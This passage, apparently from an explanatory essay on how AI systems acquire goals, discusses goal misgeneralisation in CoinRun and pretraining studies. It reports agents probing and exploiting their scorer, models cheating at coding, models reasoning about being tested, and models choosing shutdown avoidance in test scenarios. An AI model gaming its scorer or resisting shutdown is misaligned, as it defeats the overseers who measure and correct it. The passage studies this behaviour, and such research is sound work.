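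If METR is right, the agents' apparent goal was close to the kind of signal that training uses and far from what the test's designers wanted. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for a study of the scorer. This case is the closest here to the human change in options, because the agents themselves found options their developers had not meant to give them, whereas in CoinRun the researchers moved the coin. The change in the agents' options was still small compared with the human change from foraging to modern medicine.

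An agent that thinks about its scorer doesn't necessarily want a high score for its own sake. A student may study past exam papers because she loves good marks, wants to get into medical school, or was told by a teacher to pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to separate such motives by telling models what a grader prefers. Reasoning about the test or the grader became more common across successive versions of OpenAI's o3. It was rare for these models to recognise that their preferences were being tested and then knowingly answer against the grader. GPT-5.5, a later model, did so markedly more often, but only in one of the test's formats. So a model can reason a lot about its grader and still sometimes choose an answer that will lower its score.

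### What behaviour leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases like the maze in which every door is red. In one of its examples, an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct might learn to judge whether code is correct, or only whether it looks correct. The difference would appear when somebody wrote code designed to mislead the agent.

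Langosco and colleagues treat inferring a goal from behaviour as a problem in probability. A goal's probability after we see some behaviour is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the goal makes that behaviour. Suppose we initially think it three times as likely that the CoinRun agent wants the coin as that it wants to go right. A thousand perfect training levels leave the odds at 3 to 1, because both goals make that behaviour equally likely. Then the agent runs past a coin that has been moved. If an agent that wants the coin would do this 2% of the time and one that wants to go right would do it 90% of the time, the odds become 3 × 0.02 to 0.9, or 1 to 15.

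However, the calculation compares only the goals on our list. Before anyone made the wall permeable, "go to the wall" fitted the evidence as well as "go right", and goals that nobody has thought of may still fit it. The calculation also assumes that the agent isn't adjusting its behaviour to the test, but a capable system may do so.

Looking inside a network can reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues mixed small amounts of bad data into otherwise good training sets. With 5% bad data, the models still scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active. It was also more active in the models that had learned to cheat at coding, which had passed the same test.

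But an active feature isn't a goal. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that changed most in training didn't necessarily affect behaviour the most, and only a fifth of the features they selected as promising caused misalignment when strengthened. Wang and colleagues knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, which makes the search far easier.

### Goals learned from human writing

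The toxic persona fits Collier's argument that AIs are less likely to develop alien values because their training starts from human writing. An AI's goals may be more familiar than the example of evolution suggests and still be bad.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI in a model's training text affects how the model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of text. They then gave each model thousands of situations and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one that would bring it some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The questions came from articles and textbooks on AI safety.

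| Text used in pretraining | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and reports of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and reports of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the text. Other AI models had written them about the same situations as the article questions, so the fall from 45% to 9% may partly reflect training on similar material. The textbook questions are a better test because none of the added documents dealt with them, and the rate fell just as sharply there. Bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

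To find the human sources of villainous behaviour, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found stories of villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same content did. Subject matter alone is evidently not enough. It may also matter whether the text shows an assistant answering a user or is phrased the way an AI writes.

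This makes it harder to say how much human writing itself shapes an AI's goals. The best evidence that it does is the fall from 45% to 31% when Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from the pretraining text, since that discussion came from the web and wasn't written for the experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the filter removed about 9% of the text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

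The examples of well-behaved AIs still had an effect after further training to make the models helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read these examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Brown and Young's agents also kept preferences from their first round of training. Developers who choose the early material well benefit from this persistence in a way that natural selection could not.

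But choosing the good action in a written question is much easier than passing up an advantage in the middle of a long task. Tice and colleagues did their further training with example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, not long tasks scored by results. Heavy training on such tasks might preserve less of what a model learned from human writing, and the agents that tried to find out how their scorer worked are a reason to test this.
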